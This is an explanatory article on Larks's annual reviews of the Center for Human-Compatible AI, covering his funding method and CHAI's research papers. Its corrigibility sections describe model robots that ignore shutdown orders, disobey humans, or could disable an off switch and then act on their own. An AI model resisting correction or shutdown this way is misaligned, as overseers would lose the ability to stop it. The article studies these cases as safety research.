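# Larks's annual evaluations of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016–2021

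## How Larks compared AI safety charities

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, founded the centre, which opened in August 2016. Its researchers work on AI safety from within mainstream machine learning. Much of their work concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what people want from their behaviour, so that a machine can learn its goals from them instead of relying on a programmer to specify them all.

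From 2016 to 2021, the pseudonymous author Larks assessed CHAI every year, along with other organisations working on the dangers of advanced AI. Each review covered that year's research and came out around December on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with money or time. Larks, who describes his background as institutional investment, compared his role to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities for donors, and that of a securities analyst.

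Larks wrote for people who had already chosen AI risk as the cause they wanted to fund, and he did not weigh it against other causes. In 2016 these donors lacked a comparison of the charities. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had reviewed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit doing mathematical safety research, without comparing it with any alternative. Owen Cotton-Barratt had explained why he gave to MIRI, but he worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and could hardly donate to his own employer, so Larks thought donors could learn little from his choice about which of the two was better.

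### From a year's papers to a donation

Larks started with papers, and each review covers December to the following November because he published before the year ended and included the previous December to make up for the missing month. He relied mostly on public information and asked a few simple questions by email. This kept him from favouring people he knew socially and let readers check most of what he wrote, though he accepted that a lot of the field's discussion happened in private documents he never saw.

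He then had to judge how valuable each paper was, because nobody can directly measure how much a paper lowers the chance of a catastrophe. GiveWell, by contrast, can count years of life, and an investor can count profits. In 2016, for example, he asked how much new insight a paper gave into the strategic situation, or how much progress it made on what an AI should do when it is unsure what is right. He also asked whether somebody with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. Makers of autonomous cars have their own reasons to prevent crashes, so a donor adds less by funding research on that. He marked papers down if they also made AI systems more capable.

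Larks rated technical results highly because each can build on the last, whereas a new overview of the field tends to replace the old one. He admitted that, as a non-expert, he found wordy papers much easier to evaluate, even though he thought technical ones were much more valuable.

Next he set output against budget. That gives a rough average, the amount of useful research per dollar already spent, and what a donor needs to know is what the next dollar would do. An organisation can do superb work and have no use for more money. So from the 2018 review on he also looked at reserves, using a figure usually called runway:

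runway in years = (cash + pledged grants) ÷ next year's budget

At the end of 2021, for instance, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group studying several kinds of disaster, had about $600,000 and planned to spend about $350,000 the next year, so its money would last 1.7 years. AI Safety Support, which coached people entering the field, had $440,000 and planned to spend $650,000, which gave it 0.7 years. Larks called the calculation "very naïve" and treated it as a hint of how urgently a group needed money. It overstates how long the money will last if an organisation is about to grow, and it is of little use where grants expire on fixed dates.

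Larks's rule of thumb was that a charity did not need much more than about 18 months of reserves. He could see why charities wanted reserves, since they are costly to set up and shut down, have no product to sell, and depend on fickle donors. But unspent money does no good, and future donors can pay for future work. He also worried that an organisation with large reserves no longer has to convince anyone of its value and might, as he put it, go rogue. A charity with a year's money in December can add whatever that season's appeal brings in, which gives it time to raise more the following winter. The rule is a sensible default for a small charity that depends on each appeal. It fits less well where an organisation has to promise several years of pay to hire anyone, as universities often do.

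Larks judged organisations by what they had already published, and he knew this favoured the established ones. Many funders, he wrote, held "a sort of Great Man theory of investment", in which they find someone brilliant and back them. He saw merit in that but feared it sent money to good talkers and to friends of the funder. For new organisations, he proposed that people who know the founders fund the early years, as they do with start-ups, and that the wider public donate once there is a record to inspect.

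Larks gave outreach little credit. Interest in AI safety had grown a lot, but he could not tell who was responsible for that, as he could with a paper. He was also wary of crediting workshops, because a good workshop ought to lead to papers, which he could judge. This reflected his view that the problem would be solved by persuading AI researchers through good technical work. He thought policy outreach to the general public was probably harmful on balance, because governments follow expert opinion on technical subjects and a campaign for regulation might turn the experts hostile. He offered this as an impression, and acknowledged that scientists had been fairly content with strict safety rules for nuclear power.

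In 2021 Larks added a question asking each organisation which other one it would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects, was named far more often than any other. He took this result seriously but noted that such a poll favours well-known and well-connected groups.

Each review ends with where Larks planned to donate his own money, written in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Repeating the shift decodes the text. He wanted readers to reach their own conclusions before seeing his.

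### A university centre under this method

Larks compared charities' output with their budgets, which was hard to do for CHAI. A reviewer can cover everything a small charity did in a year if it published one report, but CHAI and its associated academics wrote far more than Larks could get through. He picked the papers that interested him most and warned that his survey understated CHAI's output more than anyone else's. Because he chose what looked like the best work, these papers were also presumably better than CHAI's average. He was therefore comparing a full year's spending with a hand-picked sample of papers.

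Shared authorship also made the charities harder to compare, since nearly every paper in the field had more than one author, and co-authors often worked at different organisations. Larks gave credit mainly to the first author's organisation, because in most disciplines the first author does most of the work. If someone belonged to both a safety organisation and a university, he credited the safety organisation. If a CHAI researcher was third author on an Oxford paper, CHAI got little credit. Larks acknowledged that his rule discounted work with outside co-authors, even though they may be a good thing because they bring new people into the field.

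Larks then had to separate the safety research from the rest, because CHAI's academics worked on near-term problems as well as the long-term risks his readers cared about. He saw this as a drawback that came with a strength, since CHAI dealt with mainstream academia better than many of its peers did. He included papers that seemed relevant to him, a test he called subjective and said he applied imperfectly. He also believed the field was producing a lot of weak work, and he mostly followed the custom of not naming it. When a CHAI paper is missing from a review, readers therefore can't tell whether he considered it off-topic, hadn't read it or thought it was bad.

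In 2016 Larks suggested that belonging to a university might protect a group against theft and mismanagement, though not always, since Imperial College had misplaced $333,000 belonging to a charity it housed. He also saw a risk of fungibility, where a donation replaces money that would have come from elsewhere. If a university or a big foundation cuts its own support when small donors appear, the small donors have in effect given to the university or the foundation.

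Larks said in his 2020 and 2021 reviews that he generally did not check proofs and trusted researchers to have reported their simulations honestly. In his notes on individual papers, he often admitted that he had lost track of the argument. His verdicts on CHAI's more mathematical work are therefore closer to an intelligent outsider's assessment than to peer review.

### Friends, drafts and conflicts

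Larks began with strict views on conflicts of interest. In 2016 he found the disclosures in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI "painful to read" and complained that analysts should not share a house with the people they assess, or date their colleagues. His own ties were milder. He had been an intern at MIRI, and in 2017 he disclosed friends at CHAI and at four other organisations in the review. He had none at GCRI, so he told readers who worried about bias to give GCRI extra weight. He had no financial ties beyond his donations. In 2020 he added that his wife had done contract work for Open Philanthropy, one of CHAI's funders. In 2020 and 2021 he showed CHAI a draft of its section, as he did with most of the organisations he covered. This helps catch factual mistakes, and it also gives the organisation a chance to argue with the review before anyone else has read it.

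The 2021 review opened with a much broader warning. Larks had many conflicts of interest by then, and another ethical obligation stopped him from listing them all. He asked readers to assume that he might be conflicted about every organisation in the review and not to treat his own donation as a recommendation. He was right to warn them, but the warning is nearly impossible to use. A sceptical reader knew in 2017 which way to adjust for possible bias, but in 2021 could only go back to the papers and the accounts.

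### What readers made of it

By the end of 2017, the first review, *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, was tied for the most upvoted post in the forum's history. One commenter had been struggling with the same decision, and another valued the post as an overview of the research. The forum later awarded a prize to *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. The judges singled out its hidden conclusions, its disclosures and its advice on how to read such a long post. They thought readers could get something from it even if they disagreed with Larks.

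Alex Flint wrote the most searching response to the 2020 review. He had helped check drafts of the first two reviews, and Larks had linked to his account of CHAI's research. Flint admired the labour and thought Larks was right to form an overall judgement of the papers instead of counting them. But that judgement depends on what makes safety research valuable. Flint thought it was "depth", meaning work that really moves understanding forward, and he doubted that anyone could spot it quickly. He asked which papers from 2012 or 2018 had it, and found the question very difficult to answer even with years of hindsight, which an annual reviewer doesn't have.

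Flint objected more sharply to what Larks called the research flywheel. In this cycle, researchers identify interesting problems, which attracts newcomers, and then solve some of them, which gives the field prestige and attracts more people. Flint called this "completely wrong". He argued that more people and more papers would by default make deep work harder, as happens in a sprawling company or codebase, because most people cannot ignore the noise around them. A commenter named Linda replied that researchers ignore one another's papers quite easily, and that the pressure to publish does more harm. Flint then narrowed his claim, saying that he welcomed anyone who sincerely wanted to help but distrusted growth through prestige and other incentives.

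This matters for CHAI, since a Berkeley research group offers newcomers that kind of prestige. Its pull is a benefit in Larks's model but could be harmful in Flint's. Larks kept the flywheel in the 2021 review and said he hoped it would lead a growing share of AI researchers to choose safer techniques without politicians or voters having to make them.

Rohin Shah's reply was shorter and warmer. In *What's been happening in AI alignment*, Shah had introduced himself as a sixth-year PhD student at CHAI and the writer of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research. By the time of the 2020 review, he had graduated and was moving to the AI company DeepMind. He replied to Larks with the entry he planned to run in the newsletter. He wrote that he looked forward to the review every year, partly because it showed him how much his own digest missed, and that he thought anyone wanting to donate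 in the field should read it. He praised the review's coverage but did not comment on whether Larks had weighed the organisations correctly. He was also not a neutral judge, since Larks had just praised his newsletter very highly in the CHAI section.

Another reader checked Larks's statement that a long CHAI research agenda argued against ever building AI that humans cannot control, even as a defence against other AI. The reader found plenty of reasons in the agenda why such AI is dangerous, but no argument that it is decisively worse than the alternative. Larks summarised so many papers in a line or two each that some slips of this kind seem likely.

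### The end of the series and its successors

The 2021 review was the last. In it, Larks had advertised for a research assistant because he was spending more time gathering scattered information and less time analysing it. He later explained that the reviews had come to involve a huge amount of "somewhat painful work" and that he had never been sure how many people they helped. They collected plenty of upvotes, but so did posts that took far less effort. Some donors told him they had used the reviews, sometimes years afterwards and generally without giving any figures. He thought the highlight was a mention by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, though he knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result. One reader offered to pay for reviews of 2022 and 2023.

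The closest successor is a series of "shallow reviews" that began in 2023. In the first, Gavin and his co-authors wanted to let researchers look up who was working on what, and wrote that, unlike Larks, they were not mainly trying to direct donations. They sorted the field by research agenda and listed the people, recent outputs, funders and known critiques for each. For donors, they included a short list of grant-makers and programmes. CHAI fits poorly into this layout, as it did into Larks's. In 2024 the reviewers put it under "Miscellaneous", with groups that are hard to classify or that pursue many lines of work.

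*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the newest edition and the third in the series. It organises some 800 links, leaves out policy and strategy, and does not recommend where to donate. Its authors spent about two hours on each entry and described themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the material. Covering so much so quickly can lead to errors. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with an entry in the review, found that the titles given for its three outputs did not match any real papers and that a critique listed against it did not exist. The commenter suspected that a language model was responsible. The authors told another reader that they had written the review themselves and had disclosed where they used language models. They are considering replacing the annual edition with a continuously updated one.

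## The 2016 and 2017 reviews: a new centre that already had funding

When Larks published his first review in December 2016, CHAI was four months old. Everything on its publications page seemed to predate its opening, so he had no past output to judge. He still thought there was a good chance CHAI would do good work, because Russell had already written relevant papers.

*The Off-Switch Game*, a paper with CHAI's support, had just come out. Four Berkeley researchers posted it online on 24 November 2016, according to Timelines' wiki page *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Larks linked to slides on the same subject in his first review and covered the paper itself a year later.

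### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Larks paid most attention to an earlier paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which describes two flaws in using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to give robots the right goals. The first is that the robot may adopt a person's goals as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself. The second is that the method assumes people act as efficiently as they can, as if nobody were watching, but people teach poorly when they act that way.

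Their alternative, known as CIRL, is a game in which a human and a robot share one payoff, the human's reward. The reward function depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. In each round, both see the state of the world and each other's actions. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, although nobody programs in either behaviour.

In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would then infer a strong preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.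 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that she should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. They also ran a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, in which the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones.

Larks said the paper was about how an AI should explore when a human is teaching it the value of different outcomes. He found two papers by Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute and co-authors more promising, because they did not assume that the AI could directly observe an outcome's value. Larks seems to have misread CIRL. Both players formally receive the reward, which may have misled him, but the robot's strategy can depend only on the states and actions it has seen.

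A better reason to prefer the Evans papers is that they model people who are ignorant or inconsistent, whereas the human in CIRL knows exactly what she wants. Larks thought the Evans papers were some of the best work on the subject, though he noted that they could not separate preferences from biases. Someone who keeps skipping the gym may dislike exercise or may keep putting it off, and the behaviour looks the same either way. Larks also suggested that CIRL might help with corrigibility, which is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Both of the CHAI papers he discussed the following year were about corrigibility.

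### The founding money

Larks wrote that CHAI had over $5m from the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust, the Californian research centre CITRIS and the Future of Humanity Institute. Larks probably meant the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also works on AI risk, instead of the Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy (2016) announced a grant of $5,555,550 over five years and listed Russell's other funding as roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA, and $1.5m from Leverhulme over ten years. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016), the Future of Life Institute's announcement, also named the institute and DARPA as funders. CHAI's website lists the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Leverhulme and CITRIS as sponsors. The same page mentions the Future of Humanity Institute, but not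 as a sponsor.

The slip doesn't affect Larks's argument. He thought CHAI had enough funding. If it could not produce a substantial amount of research in a year with that much money, more money probably wouldn't help, and if it could, donors could review the results then. He allowed for an exception if funding had a threshold effect, since an organisation might be able to hire a critical mass of top researchers with $6m but not with $5.9m. A donor who believed this about CHAI would have had a reason to give at once, though a small donor's gift is unlikely to be the one that reaches the threshold.

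But Open Philanthropy's grant had to last five years. Spread evenly, it came to about $1.1m a year, while Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5m to $2m in its first year and later about $7m a year. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to provide substantial money soon. It gave a 50% chance that, two years on, CHAI would be spending at least $2m a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. So CHAI could probably have used more money even without a threshold effect. A small donor could still reasonably wait a year, since a centre that has just opened can't hire everyone at once.

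Larks wished CHAI good luck but donated instead to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, giving somewhat more to MIRI, with a smaller gift to GCRI. He was more confident that the Future of Humanity Institute's work would be useful, but he believed that nobody else would do MIRI's work.

### The off-switch game

In 2017 CHAI was not looking for more funding, so Larks discussed only two of its papers. Both were about whether a machine that learns what people want will also let them stop it.

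A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal would remove that reason. The paper models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

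Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. The human knows which, and the robot knows only the odds. Its options are worth:

- acting: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a human who never errs: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring is best because the human blocks the action only when it would do harm. Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

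0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 10 × e = 7 − 10e

Deferring beats acting only when e, her error rate, is below 0.3. Deferring is worth 6 if she errs a tenth of the time, but only 2 if she presses the switch at random, in which case the robot does better by ignoring her.

The cut-off of 0.3 is also the probability that the robot's plan is bad. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that favours acting should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan will defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. A robot that is certain of +10 expects 10 from acting and 10 − 10e from deferring, so it gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect human.

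Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more general versions of these results. A robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They acknowledged exceptions, writing that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

They also argued that CIRL "naturally leads to corrigible incentives". Larks liked the paper and found its main result very intuitive once he had read it, but he doubted that corrigibility comes "naturally", or at least that it comes as strongly as we need. The example supports his doubt. The robot has a reason to defer, but that reason weakens as the robot grows more confident, which usually happens as it keeps learning about people. This is a problem because people most need the switch when the robot is confident and wrong.

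The flat error rate slightly misrepresents the paper's model, in which the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With the noise parameter β set to 5, for example, she chooses wrongly about 45% of the time when the action is worth plus or minus 1, and about 12% when it is worth plus or minus 10. Someone careless about small matters could still be trusted to stop a disaster. This assumes that she can recognise the disaster, which may be hard if the robot understands its plan much better than she does.

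Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful, especially when it has many options. They also noted that, in their model, the robot learns about the goal only from the human's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

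Later work generalised the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and criticises the original's assumptions about both as typically unrealistic. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, found that an AI must be uncertain about the human's utility if it is to leave its switch alone, though the example shows that uncertainty may not be enough.

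### When a robot should obey

The other paper, *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), was about orders in general. It compared a robot that always obeys with one that uses the human's orders to infer what she wants and then does what seems best. If the human sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is right, the second robot does better on average, but only by sometimes disobeying. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is the best choice.

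The result changes when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave the robot's model too many or too few features, the aspects of an outcome that a person might care about. With irrelevant features added, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, and it still did better than a robot that always followed orders. With features missing, it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than the always-obedient robot. They concluded that designers should err on the side of including more features.

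They also proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) while checking whether its model can explain each order individually. If the model often can't, the robot assumes the model is missing something and keeps obeying.

Larks found the analysis of this trade-off interesting and thought both papers were thoughtful. Neither convinced him that corrigibility comes naturally.

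### Carey's objection

In his section on MIRI, Larks discussed a direct reply to both papers, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI had funded. Carey argued that the results depend on the programmers having written the robot's reward function correctly. An off switch is there for when other safeguards have failed, so it should work even if the reward function is wrong.

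In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one whose true value is 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky option is therefore worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, in which case the robot calculates the value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54, and takes the risky option whatever the human recommends. This error leads to the −50 outcome 5% of the time, which lowers the average by 2.5. Because no outcome is worth more than 2, the human has no strategy that can bring the average above zero.

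A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. In Carey's example, shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on. Carey then programmed the robot to always obey the button, which let the human achieve an average of 0.9. But if the robot could avoid the situation in which the button worked, the problem came back. Rewarding the robot for shutting down didn't work either, since a large enough reward made even a correctly programmed robot shut down. Carey favoured a small, separately verified shutdown module that the rest of the system had no incentive to remove.

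Larks agreed that any AI's model of human values would very likely be partly wrong, and that this could be catastrophic for a very capable system. He was less sure that the examples added much. Carey's robot assumes that humans choose the wrong action less than 1% of the time, so Larks thought it should treat a shutdown order as very strong evidence, but it seemed to ignore the order.

The robot does ignore the order. It can learn only whether θ is 0 or 1, and under its faulty formula, carrying on is better than shutting down in both cases. A shutdown order is therefore an equally unlikely mistake whichever value θ has, so the robot learns nothing about θ from it. Milli and colleagues had already proved that a robot of this kind never follows an order unless some possible value of its parameters would make that order the best action.

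Larks would have been right about a robot that allowed for a mistake in its own formula. Suppose the robot gave a 10% chance that the formula had the wrong sign. Before receiving any order, it would put the chance of disaster at 5%. Since humans would almost always order a shutdown if disaster were coming and almost never otherwise, a single order would raise its estimate to over 80%, and the robot would stop. So the disagreement is about whether designers can give an AI doubts about everything that might be wrong with it. Carey thought this was unrealistic, because reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values is intractable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, accepts that an AI may resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly.

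Larks was more impressed by Carey's discussion section, particularly an objection to the trial period that Milli and colleagues had proposed. A robot might be unable to distinguish a good action from a bad one and treat them as the same action. If the human always chose the good action during the trial, the robot would predict her choices perfectly and pass, but then do the bad one every time. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would ignore shutdown orders forever.

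A robot may also learn too little from behaviour even when its programmers have made no mistake. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) deals with actions that make sense under more than one goal. Suppose an action is the only right choice under the person's true goal and one of two equally good choices under another. A robot that starts out treating the two goals as equally likely, and sees a perfectly rational person take that action once, can become only two-thirds sure of the true goal. The human in the office-supplies example avoids this difficulty by taking the robot into account when choosing what to make.

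### The 2017 decision

Larks thought CHAI's research was good and its team promising, and he encouraged the centre to keep its website more up to date. He didn't donate because CHAI apparently had enough money, but said he could certainly imagine funding it in future if it asked for more.

He made significant donations to MIRI and GCRI, and a much smaller one to AI Impacts, which studied when advanced AI might arrive and had a budget of about $60,000. MIRI had no paper as good as its best work of 2016, but he still considered it basically irreplaceable. GCRI had produced a lot of research on about $117,000. The Future of Humanity Institute, which he had supported the year before, had asked him to leave it out of the review.

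## The 2018 and 2019 reviews: judging a larger body of research

Larks first reviewed CHAI in detail in 2018, after covering two of its papers in 2017 without donating. He commented on ten pieces of work: seven papers, a blog post, a series of blog posts and a newsletter. He described CHAI as more applied than MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute, and closer to mainstream machine learning. He generally thought its near-term work was less important, but acknowledged that the solutions might be reusable.

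Larks called his favourite papers "excellent", and in 2018 he used the word for seven, none of them from CHAI. The only CHAI work he described that way was Shah's weekly Alignment Newsletter. Shah had started his doctorate in program synthesis (getting computers to write programs) and moved to CHAI at the start of his fourth year because he had become convinced that safe AI mattered. Larks found the newsletter amazingly detailed, didn't know how Shah kept track of everything, and used it to find some of the papers for his own review. This was generous praise from a reviewer who gave outreach little credit, but a digest saves time for the whole field.

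Shah also wrote a survey of the field, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, which linked to more than 300 articles. He left the names of authors and organisations out of the text, partly so that readers would judge arguments without relying on who had made them. Larks could not easily do the same, because his readers had to choose an organisation to fund.

### Explanations, contracts and silly rules

Larks wrote most about *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli and colleagues, 2018), which studies how much a model's explanations reveal about the model. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by adding up 100 facts about them, each with its own weight. Someone who sees only the scores needs 100 of them to work out the weights, but someone who can ask how the score would change with each fact learns all the weights from one answer. Milli and colleagues showed that such answers can also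 be used to reconstruct some neural networks quickly, which is a problem for a company that wants to explain its model but keep it secret.

Larks didn't think explaining AI decisions was very important, but he saw another use for the result. An AI can ask people only a limited number of questions about what they value. Instead of asking many times whether someone would pull a lever, it could ask what would make them more likely to pull it. He noticed that such a question might count as many questions, one for each factor. In the bank example it does, because either method takes 100 numbers. He hoped most factors would barely matter, so a person would need to name only a few. The bigger difficulty is that people often misjudge what drives their choices, while software can report its weights exactly. Larks's idea is a reasonable suggestion for further research, but the paper offers little evidence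 for it.

Two other papers compared AI alignment with human institutions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, drew on the economics of contracts, which can never cover every case. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention it, because law, custom and common sense supply what the contract leaves out. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has none of these to guide it. Larks thought the paper made this point well, but that AI safety researchers already knew most of the lessons it drew from economics. The parts on signalling and on a 1997 paper by Aghion and Tirole interested him, though he admitted that he hadn't really understood them or had time to look into them.

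The other paper, *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019), defines silly rules as rules with no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, and finds that they can make a group more robust. Larks explained that people who see a group enforce its silly rules can expect it to enforce the important ones, and if it stops enforcing the silly ones, they know to leave early.

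Suppose a healthy group punishes 90% of violations and a failing group punishes 50%. A newcomer who initially thinks the two equally likely should put the chance that the group is healthy at 64% after seeing one violation punished, and at 95% after seeing five punished in a row. If people seldom break the important rules, the newcomer may wait a long time to see five cases, and punished violations of silly rules supply them sooner.

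Larks was confused by the conclusion that AI systems should learn which rules are silly, since he thought this might destroy the signal. It would if the systems then ignored those rules, but a system can know that a rule is silly and still follow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested only that an AI's model of human norms may need to represent silly rules. An AI that couldn't tell silly rules from important ones might treat a breach of the dress code as seriously as a theft.

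Larks was briefer about the rest. He thought *Active Inverse Reward Design* was very clever, but would have liked more examples. Its system treats the goal a designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wants, then asks questions to reduce the remaining uncertainty. He approved of applying inverse reinforcement learning to Atari games, because success at video games is prestigious in the field and could help persuade other researchers that safe methods work. He found Shah's series on value learning a nice introduction, though most of it was not new.

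He also quite liked a paper by Reddy and colleagues on people who misunderstand their surroundings. If a player crashes a simulated spacecraft because he misjudges the controls, a naive observer might conclude that he wanted to crash. Reddy and colleagues first used tasks with known goals to learn what people believed about the controls, then used those beliefs to infer people's goals on new tasks. They tested the method with 12 people. Larks doubted that researchers ever know someone's goals for certain, but thought they might know them better in some areas than in others.

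### MIRI's secrecy and the first donation

MIRI announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its results private by default. Larks had given to MIRI for years because he thought nobody else would do its work. He now had almost nothing from 2018 to judge, which he found "very awkward to deal with".

He took the case for secrecy seriously, because some safety research could help people build dangerous systems, and donors who insist on seeing everything pressure researchers to publish it. But a charity might also publish nothing because it had failed, was doing something wrong, or, as he put it, because "it is fun to fool ourselves into thinking we have exciting secrets". A donor can't tell these cases apart, and a policy of funding whoever asks for trust would attract charlatans. He also worried that hiding the best work would make the field look unproductive to potential recruits.

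Larks considered some ways around this. Donors could rely on researchers of impeccable morals whose moral code they understood, but he didn't think the staff of MIRI, or of many other organisations, met that standard. Large donors could also read the secret work and vouch for it to small ones, but he didn't know of any such arrangement at MIRI. Having large donors vouch for the work seems the most practical idea, although small donors would then depend on the large donors' judgement and independence.

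He decided that he could not "in good faith" donate to MIRI. He donated to CHAI and GCRI instead, without stating the amounts. He said that the quality and volume of CHAI's work had impressed him, and that it had more room for additional funding than the Future of Humanity Institute, which had just received $13.4m over three years from Open Philanthropy. Oxford's rules also required the institute to have the money for a researcher's whole contract before hiring, which made it more expensive to support.

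Since 2017, Larks had read much more of CHAI's work, and MIRI had stopped showing him its own. His view of the two research approaches had changed less. He wrote that donors who wanted to make present-day machine learning safer would probably prefer CHAI, while those who wanted to reason directly about superintelligence would probably prefer MIRI. He wasn't sure how to weigh the two approaches against each other. CHAI's location also counted slightly against it. Larks disliked the concentration of AI safety groups in the San Francisco Bay Area and would have moved CHAI almost anywhere other than Berkeley.

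The finances make the decision harder to explain. CHAI gave Larks detailed accounts, and he estimated that it had about two years of expenses in reserve and a 2019 budget of about $3m. He didn't publish the amount in reserve or CHAI's 2018 spending. Two years at $3m would imply reserves of about $6m, but that year he subtracted committed annual funding from the budget before dividing the reserves by it, so the true figure could be lower. If CHAI had $1m a year already committed, for example, two years of runway would mean $4m in reserve.

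Either way, CHAI had two years of funding, and Larks thought in the 2018 review that a charity needed no more than one. A commenter objected that under this limit, a charity that raises money once a year would come close to bankruptcy every year. Larks defended the rule but conceded that it was unfair to other December donors, because it left them to give first. Larks also conceded that 18 months, which CHAI still exceeded, might be a more reasonable limit.

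Larks also counted MIRI's large reserves against it, although MIRI had only about 1.5 years of runway. Ought, a San Francisco non-profit studying how to break hard questions into easy ones, had even less, about half a year. Larks was torn about donating to Ought but, more strangely, decided that it needed funds slightly less than some other groups did. Its application to renew a grant from Open Philanthropy may have influenced him, but Ought expected to need more money even if the application succeeded. Larks seems to have backed CHAI because he liked its research, with runway playing a small part.

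### Biases, vases and side effects

In 2019 Larks discussed five CHAI papers and a book by Russell. He noted that CHAI was expanding to universities outside Berkeley and that Shah now had help with the newsletter. Larks called two of the papers excellent, as many as for the Future of Humanity Institute and more than for any other organisation in the review.

One of the two was *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah and colleagues, 2019). It addresses the difficulty of separating preferences from biases, which Larks had noted in 2016. Someone who always picks tea over coffee may like tea and choose well, or may like coffee and always choose badly. Both explanations fit every choice. In a paper Larks had admired the year before, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

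Shah and colleagues tried to learn a person's biases and values together, using a neural network to imitate how the person plans. They still needed an extra assumption, such as that people choose nearly as well as they can. That assumption rules out the possibility that someone who always picks tea prefers coffee, but it doesn't help much in working out what someone who keeps skipping the gym wants. Alternatively, researchers could start from tasks where they already know what the person wants. Larks doubted this would work, because people are often most irrational about what matters most to them, such as love.

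Larks wrote that the paper showed how something impossible in theory could be possible in practice. He said the system did a decent job in its tests, and that he didn't really understand why. This was too generous, because Shah and colleagues reported mixed results. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network planned less accurately than an exact method, and the resulting loss was much larger than the gain from learning the biases. They concluded that designers would still need to build in some knowledge of human biases. The paper is valuable largely because it tested an approach many people hoped would work and found that it mostly didn't.

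Another paper by Shah and colleagues, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), used people's surroundings as evidence of their preferences. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot can learn something about what they want before it sees them do anything. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been taking care not to break it.

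Suppose people have crossed a room 20 times and a vase in it is still intact. If they didn't care about the vase, each crossing would have had a 10% chance of breaking it, and its chance of surviving all 20 would have been 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they did care, the risk would have been 0.5% per crossing and the chance of survival about 90%. A robot that initially thought both possibilities equally likely should now be about 88% sure that they care. After a single crossing it would be only 52.5% sure, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many times people have crossed the room.

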